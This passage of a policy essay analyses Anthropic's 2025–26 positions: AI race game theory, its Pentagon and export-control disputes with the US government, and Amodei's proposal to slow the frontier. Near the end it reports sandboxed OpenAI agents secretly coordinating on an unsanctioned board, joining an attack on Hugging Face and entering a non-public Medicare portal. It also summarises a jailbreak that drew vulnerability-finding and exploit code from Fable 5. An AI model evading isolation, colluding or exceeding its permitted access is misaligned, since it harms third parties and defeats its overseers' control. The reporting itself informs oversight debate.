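|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
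| 24 months | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A longer lead raises the ceiling on safety in both columns, as Anthropic argued. But the ceiling would not rise if a policy doubled both the lead, from 12 to 24 months, and the rival's enmity, from 0.5 to 1. If a chip control raised the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the ceiling would drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

The model assumes all teams have the same enmity, but only the second team's matters in the derivation. While the United States leads China, that enmity is China's fear of an American victory. Warnings to Congress about Chinese dominance may raise American enmity without affecting the ceiling, as long as the United States stays ahead. Statements about what Beijing would lose are more harmful. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a clear example, because it suggests to the Chinese Communist Party that it could collapse as the Soviet Union did.

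Sharing the gains has the opposite effect. Bova and colleagues added to the model a promise by the winner to give part of its gains to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the losers consider those gifts only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. With a gap of 0.3, the safety ceiling rises from 0.3 to 0.48. They were writing about companies, but Amodei's entente includes a similar offer to other countries. His offer would reduce Chinese enmity less if it depended on political change in Beijing.

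The more serious difficulty for Anthropic is that *D* is the gap between the first- and second-place labs, whatever their nationality. In 2026 a leading American lab's nearest competitor was usually another American lab. If the two are 0.05 apart and enmity is 0.5, the leader can sustain safety of only 0.1, even if every Chinese lab is far behind. Chip controls on China don't widen that gap, and a buildout that supplies all the American labs may not either. American companies may fear one another's success less than they fear China's, which would help somewhat. Still, on this model a national lead adds little safety unless laws restrain the companies that share it. Amodei recognized this when he called for a common legal framework, but the May paper's requests to policymakers include no such law.

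In the model, knowing the size of the lead can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. Public estimates of how many months separate American and Chinese labs could have that effect, though complete ignorance is not a realistic alternative.

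The teams in the game all move at once, so none can see another slow down and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, with the risk of disaster growing as the frontier moves. They suggest that the model may also apply to countries. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but not past a definite limit. In several versions of the model, that limit is close to where a monopolist would stop, so a near rival adds little danger.

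If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, however, both may race until disaster strikes. In a version of the model where the firms are uncertain about each other, low enough trust makes that the only outcome. Better monitoring does not always help at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. The two firms start level and advance at the same speed, so the model does not test the value of a two-year lead. But it suggests that trust and monitoring can provide some of the safety that Anthropic hoped to get from being ahead.

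### Does seeking a lead provoke the race?

Critics of the race framing say that a country trying to get far ahead gives its rival a reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases this objection on the racers' own assumptions. It grants that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. It cites Aschenbrenner on "complete dominance" and Amodei on "robust military superiority" as examples of the first assumption.

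If China shares these beliefs, they argue, it will see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could steal the research, which would erase the American lead. If security is too good for that, China has a reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy could avert this danger, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety work.

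Katzke and Futerman also warn that losing control of a system strong enough to defeat any military would be catastrophic, and that such a system would give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home. Amodei accepts a version of the second point, writing that tools for fighting autocracies could "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries".

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so. If mutual restraint were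 worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be.

Other theorists disagree about whether shared danger would restrain competitors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a large enough reward for coming first makes players race as if there were no risk, however great the shared catastrophe. Amodei's public answer fits the trust dilemma better. Fudenberg and Koh report that when he was asked at Davos in January 2026 about a pause that every competitor would join, he said he would prefer it, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

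The case for mutual restraint is weakest on enforcement. Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That would be true of a secret government program at a remote site, but by 2026 American companies were training their best models in commercial data centers, sometimes at the same sites that served customers. Inspectors could easily find these data centers, but it would be much harder to prove what the chips were being used for.

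A preemptive attack also looks less likely than the theory implies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over what still looked like harmless commercial activity. They think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree sharply about who was ahead. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many advanced chips, more dangerous. The chip controls Anthropic favors bear on this last risk because they make access to Taiwan's factories more valuable to China.

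How much of this applies to the May paper depends on how literally one takes its claim that the AI race has no finish line. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which they do not consider a trap. If AI is an ongoing contest in which no advantage is final, Anthropic's policy is a pursuit of general advantage. China would then have less to fear, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry. If leads instead compound into the "overwhelming AI advantage" of Anthropic's first scenario, both the urgency and China's alarm make sense. The paper therefore can't easily justify urgency while also reassuring China.

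The evidence so far weakens the strongest version of the objection. By mid-2026, after more than three years of American chip controls, China still had no known national project to build AGI, though that could change once its leaders see the stakes more clearly.

In his ChinAI essay on the May paper, Ding compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, an opinion article from the American right, agreed that the United States must beat China but objected to outsourcing the strategy to a single company. It favored spreading American AI widely and expressed suspicion of Anthropic's safety rules.

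### Talking to China from in front

Anthropic responded to the charge of provocation by arguing that a lead makes agreement easier. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and wrote that the talks had the best prospects when the United States had "a large capabilities advantage". In its first scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, China is close enough to hope to win and has less reason to accept limits.

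The case for a long lead has some merit. A country two years ahead can slow down first, and let its rival see it do so, at little risk to itself. This is valuable in a trust dilemma, where each side waits for proof that the other will hold back. A country only three months ahead would be gambling if it did the same.

But the weaker side also has to want the agreement. A deal that freezes both countries where they are would keep China behind, so the larger the gap, the less attractive the deal is to China. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favor weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to launch one. That agreement was meant to preserve each side's ability to deter the other. In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States is far enough ahead to deter China, but the scenario includes little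 about what would reassure China in return.

Washington could offer to relax some chip controls if China accepted inspections of its largest data centers, for example, or agreed to test dangerous models before release. The May paper calls for tighter controls but does not name any Chinese concession that would justify easing them. Without such terms, Beijing has little reason to believe that cooperation would change how the United States treats it.

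## February–June 2026: the government turns security powers on Anthropic

In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration twice used national-security powers against Anthropic. In March the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for almost three weeks. These cases raise the worry that by calling its product vital to national security, a company gives officials a reason to take control of it. Critics of the race framing mostly have the opposite worry, that the framing protects AI companies from the government.

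### Two limits on military use

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025, the month Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control).

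In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported.

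Anthropic wanted the limits partly because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law Anthropic had suggested for forcing grid connections, to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

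The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mainly over who should set the limits. A promise to act lawfully gives people no more protection than the law does, and ASIS International pointed out that the department could change its own policies on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

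Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while it found a replacement.

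### What the courts decided

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives broader power, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

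Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

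Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, an odd message to send to a company suspected of sabotage. Lin also read Section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

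The government's case is stronger on who controls military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer might have to wait for a company's approval during a crisis. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had since confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

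This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. But it doesn't explain why Trump barred Anthropic from civilian agencies, or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the department. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, although it said the case raised "novel and difficult questions." It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

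On September 25 the court ruled for the department, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the 2–1 decision. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

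The two rulings conflict only in part, because they involve different laws and the appeals court did not have to rule on Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors. But the courts took very different views of how far judges should trust the government's account of a security risk. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none, while the appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job.

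The dispute is also evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to give a high estimate in a lawsuit, but Hegseth had warned the company before it refused that he would cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. The likely cost was much greater than the few hundred million dollars Anthropic gave up by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, and it may have gained some goodwill, but probably not enough to make the refusal commercially worthwhile.

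Anthropic took this risk to limit what an elected American government could do with AI. That fit Amodei's talk of defending democracy better than seeking Gulf investment did.

### The June order

The government kept working with Anthropic on security while the lawsuits continued. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Amodei discussed possible uses of the model with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

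On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a more advanced model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered this kind of model too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

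Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

The order's legal basis was export control, the same kind of power Anthropic wanted Washington to use against China. Under export control rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The order covered access to a finished model, whereas the controls Anthropic had supported covered chips.

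Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the cause was a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and later confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

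Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, and warned that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

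The government still had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had described the dangers of Mythos-class models in the spring, and officials could not know on June 12 whether the reported flaw was the only one. Fortune (2026) reported that the cyber abilities of new models had worried officials in Washington, who wanted to keep them from criminals and hostile states. A short suspension while experts checked the report could have been sensible, but an order based on nationality was poorly suited to the problem because American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones.

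### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

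On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer required a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. The order had lasted 18 days and kept the public from using Fable 5 for about 19, though some commentators said twenty.

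Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic promised to:

- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that it could test them before general release;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and compute for joint security research;
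- help develop a voluntary testing standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, some based on earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how many the government had demanded. The commitments go further than the evaluation agreement in Biden's revoked order on federal land. But they depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation, and Anthropic said laws should set such rules for the whole industry.

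### The limits on OpenAI

The administration's next target was GPT-5.6, a new OpenAI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that two White House offices had raised concerns. It also reported that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model. OpenAI agreed to release it first to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

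The legal status of this arrangement was unclear. OpenAI described it as a request and said it had been showing the model to officials for a month. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to sources, Lutnick had also called Altman to warn him against a public release without government approval. When the limits ended in early July, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not received clearance because it needed none (*Scoop*, 2026). If both accounts are accurate, the administration pressured OpenAI into a delay that it did not claim the power to order.

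OpenAI's experience weakens the theory that the June order simply continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic did receive a binding order after its release, while OpenAI negotiated before its own, but timing could explain much of that difference. Officials could no longer arrange a small preview once Fable 5 was on sale.

### Anthropic's grid proposal and the powers used against it

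In 2026 the government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models and for what, much as Anthropic's proposal for forced grid connections would have overridden utilities' decisions.

| Action | Legal power | Security reason | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's grid proposal, July 2025 | Defense Production Act | Leadership in AI preserves democracies' military advantage | Make a utility connect a training site |
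| Hegseth's threat, February 2026 | Defense Production Act | Claude is essential to national security | Make Anthropic drop its limits on military use |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Two procurement laws | Anthropic might tamper with its models | Keep Claude out of military systems |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export controls | Users might get around the safeguards | Stop access by foreign nationals |
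| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No formal order reported | Hostile users might exploit the model | Delay general release |

The grid proposal and Hegseth's threat are the closest match, since both rely on the same law and treat frontier AI as essential to defense. Hegseth's use was arguably closer to the law's purpose because the military itself wanted the product, while Anthropic's proposal would have helped a private company build a site that could also serve paying customers.

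But carrying out Hegseth's threat would have burdened Anthropic more than the proposed order would have burdened utilities. Utilities already connect customers, and the order would mainly have changed which came first, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply Claude for uses the company considered unsafe. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in a Lawfare article quoted by ASIS International that the values built into military AI were "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute." He thought the threat would never have arisen if Congress had set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

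Anthropic had also meant its proposal as a last resort. Hegseth's threat would probably fail that test, since he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. But with no outside check, a president could have declared the test met. Hegseth similarly declared that no less intrusive measure would work, and he did not explain which ones he had considered.

In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The same principle applies equally to a utility facing an emergency order on behalf of an AI company. Anthropic's grid proposal would have been more consistent with that principle if it had let the utility see the evidence of need and contest it before an independent body.

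### Safety scrutiny, control or politics

The Pentagon dispute began as a struggle over control and became political, with little scrutiny of safety. Hegseth did not say at the February meeting that Claude was unsafe, and his department wanted to remove limits that Anthropic defended partly on safety grounds. Michael later raised a concern about hidden changes to a model, which are a real problem in AI security, but the department had not raised it during 18 months of vetting or in its years of using Claude. The insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the breadth of the penalties are strong evidence that officials also wanted to make an example of the company.

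The June order came closer to safety scrutiny. Officials acted on a specific report about a safeguard, government researchers tested the repair, and Anthropic agreed to more testing. But the examination covered only one kind of misuse, and the government published no findings that would let outsiders judge whether the shutdown was justified. The government also controlled who could use the models before it had given Anthropic written evidence of a problem.

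In the technology newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Parekh (2026) described the June episode as a case of "be careful what you wish for," because Amodei had asked only days earlier for the government to have power to block dangerous models. The point is partly fair, but Amodei had asked for a law with mandatory outside tests, and the administration used an existing trade power.

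It is harder to show that Anthropic's talk of a race with China caused either episode. Michael's memo was based on Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press, and the reported reason for the June order was a jailbreak. A model that could find serious software flaws would have interested security officials even if its maker had never mentioned China. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't settle the question, because OpenAI had also used the China argument heavily.

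The security argument weakened Anthropic's position once officials had decided to act. Anthropic had asked the president to consider emergency powers for its data centers, so it couldn't easily object to the government using such powers on AI companies. It could still object to the evidence and the procedure, and it did so in both cases, with more success before Judge Lin than before the appeals court.

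## September–December 2026: slowing down while holding the lead

In January 2026 Amodei thought it was "fundamentally untenable" to slow AI development substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. On September 12 he asked the whole industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and deny it advanced chips. President Trump, Nvidia's chief executive and others then cited the race with China as a reason to reject his proposed slowdown.

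Amodei called the slowdown "pacing." Companies would keep training models and making technical progress but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

### Why Amodei changed his position

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building the next generation of models, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Anthropic had treated this process as a reason to hurry, and in September it also became a reason to slow down.

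Amodei's other reason was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an issue of Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to the board, and noticed the board only after the attack.

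The attack did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can act together in ways their developer did not intend. The 6-to-12-month forecast is much less certain because it depends on Amodei's own sense of how fast agents' abilities will grow.

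Besides targeting Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a Medicare statistics portal that was not open to the public, according to Parrack's (2026) analysis for the research group Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

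People inside the labs were also pressing for change. Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs asked the government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter. On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

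Amodei did not think he should have called for a slowdown earlier. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

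### Three steps and a limit set by China

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
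2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that each side complies.

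Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

In a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He expected those projects to run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided disaster, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

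Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The essay therefore kept the claims about power, China and compute behind Anthropic's 2025 case, but he now wanted to use the American lead for a different purpose.

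Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, but in May Anthropic had estimated only that American models were at least several months ahead. In July it warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by copying American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Under Amodei's rule, the United States could not slow down as much as he thought would do the most good unless its lead grew or China slowed down too. This explains why the plan includes both tighter chip controls and talks with Beijing. Slowing down might also reduce the lead less than the rule implies, because Chinese labs that depend on copying American models would have less to copy.

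Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He pointed out that Amodei did not specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, and that drones depend on factories, minerals and engineers as well as AI. These are reasonable concerns for anyone who wants to base a safe pace of AI development on the size of a lead. Bauschard also accused Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is less fair, because the passage he quotes says Chinese projects would run the same risk.

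In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to leaving the job to the industry. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has no such power. This is a strong objection to the voluntary version of the plan, and it supports Amodei's request that governments make the step compulsory.

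### How opponents used the race with China

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump rejected it within two days, speaking at his Doonbeg resort in Ireland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that would benefit China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

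Trump and Amodei both thought it would be disastrous to fall behind China. Amodei concluded that the United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety, while Trump wanted to keep all of it. Anthropic had been telling Washington for almost two years how much depended on that lead, and Amodei, its chief executive, now had to persuade the president that the country didn't need all of it.

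Trump probably would not have agreed even if nobody had mentioned China. The China argument gave him a patriotic reason for a policy he already preferred. He called the danger "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". In June he had signed an order that let companies decide whether the government reviewed their new models. He also found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them.

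Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the industry's best-known opponent of a slowdown. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told CBS that the United States must move "as fast as we can", but that this should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

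Trump phoned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang onstage at a conference on September 14, and Huang told him that the president "saw through all of that", referring to AI doomsaying (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). Huang had also suggested that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was also a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. Nvidia had a lot to lose, because Amodei wanted American labs to slow down and Nvidia to sell no advanced chips to China.

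David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a better argument: a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that the labs wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic later slowed down in some ways without waiting for a law. But Sacks's advice doesn't solve the problem Amodei was describing, because a company that slows down alone doesn't make its competitors' models any safer and may lose its influence over the industry.

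Leavy (2026) gave the bluntest version in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a commentary for UnHerd. Leavy thought a country could win the race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Leavy therefore feared that Amodei's plan for inspections, tests and recalls would suppress American open models while developers around the world adopted Chinese ones. People had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

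This is a real drawback, and stricter safety rules could cause it even if nobody slowed down. Leavy's claim that slowing down would be self-sabotage is weaker, because it would apply to a country that stopped while its rival kept going, and Amodei proposed slowing only as much as the American lead allowed.

### Beijing's response, the hotline and the Accord

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as new evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times carried the ministry's remarks and interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei called for restrictions to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute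 said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

These comments show the official line better than the range of Chinese opinion. Still, Xiang identified the main weakness of the plan's third step. Amodei offered China a role in making AI safer but no relief from the chip controls, so an agreement would preserve the American lead. Liu's remark also fits the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in the first half of 2026. According to Hsiao, European governments offered Amodei little help, saying that halting AI was not an option.

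The two governments were more willing to cooperate than their public statements suggested. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his follow-up essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the hotline and said the White House had encouraged further cooperation.

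With a hotline, each government would learn sooner about accidents that might otherwise look like attacks. That could make it easier to agree later on limits to what either country builds, though the hotline itself sets none. Trump made this arrangement in the same month that he accused supporters of a slowdown of helping China, which is evidence against the claim that talk of a race rules out cooperation.

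Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Huang may have influenced the Accord's name. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he led a push there to rename AI "super intelligence" and questioned Amodei about his warnings. Trump had rejected the slowdown, but his administration partly accepted the outside checks meant to accompany it.

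### Can a lead in compute pay for a slowdown?

In an October analysis for Forethought, Parrack assumed that pacing was good for safety and asked whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. Pacing here means running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack concluded that the country could, because its more important advantage is in compute.

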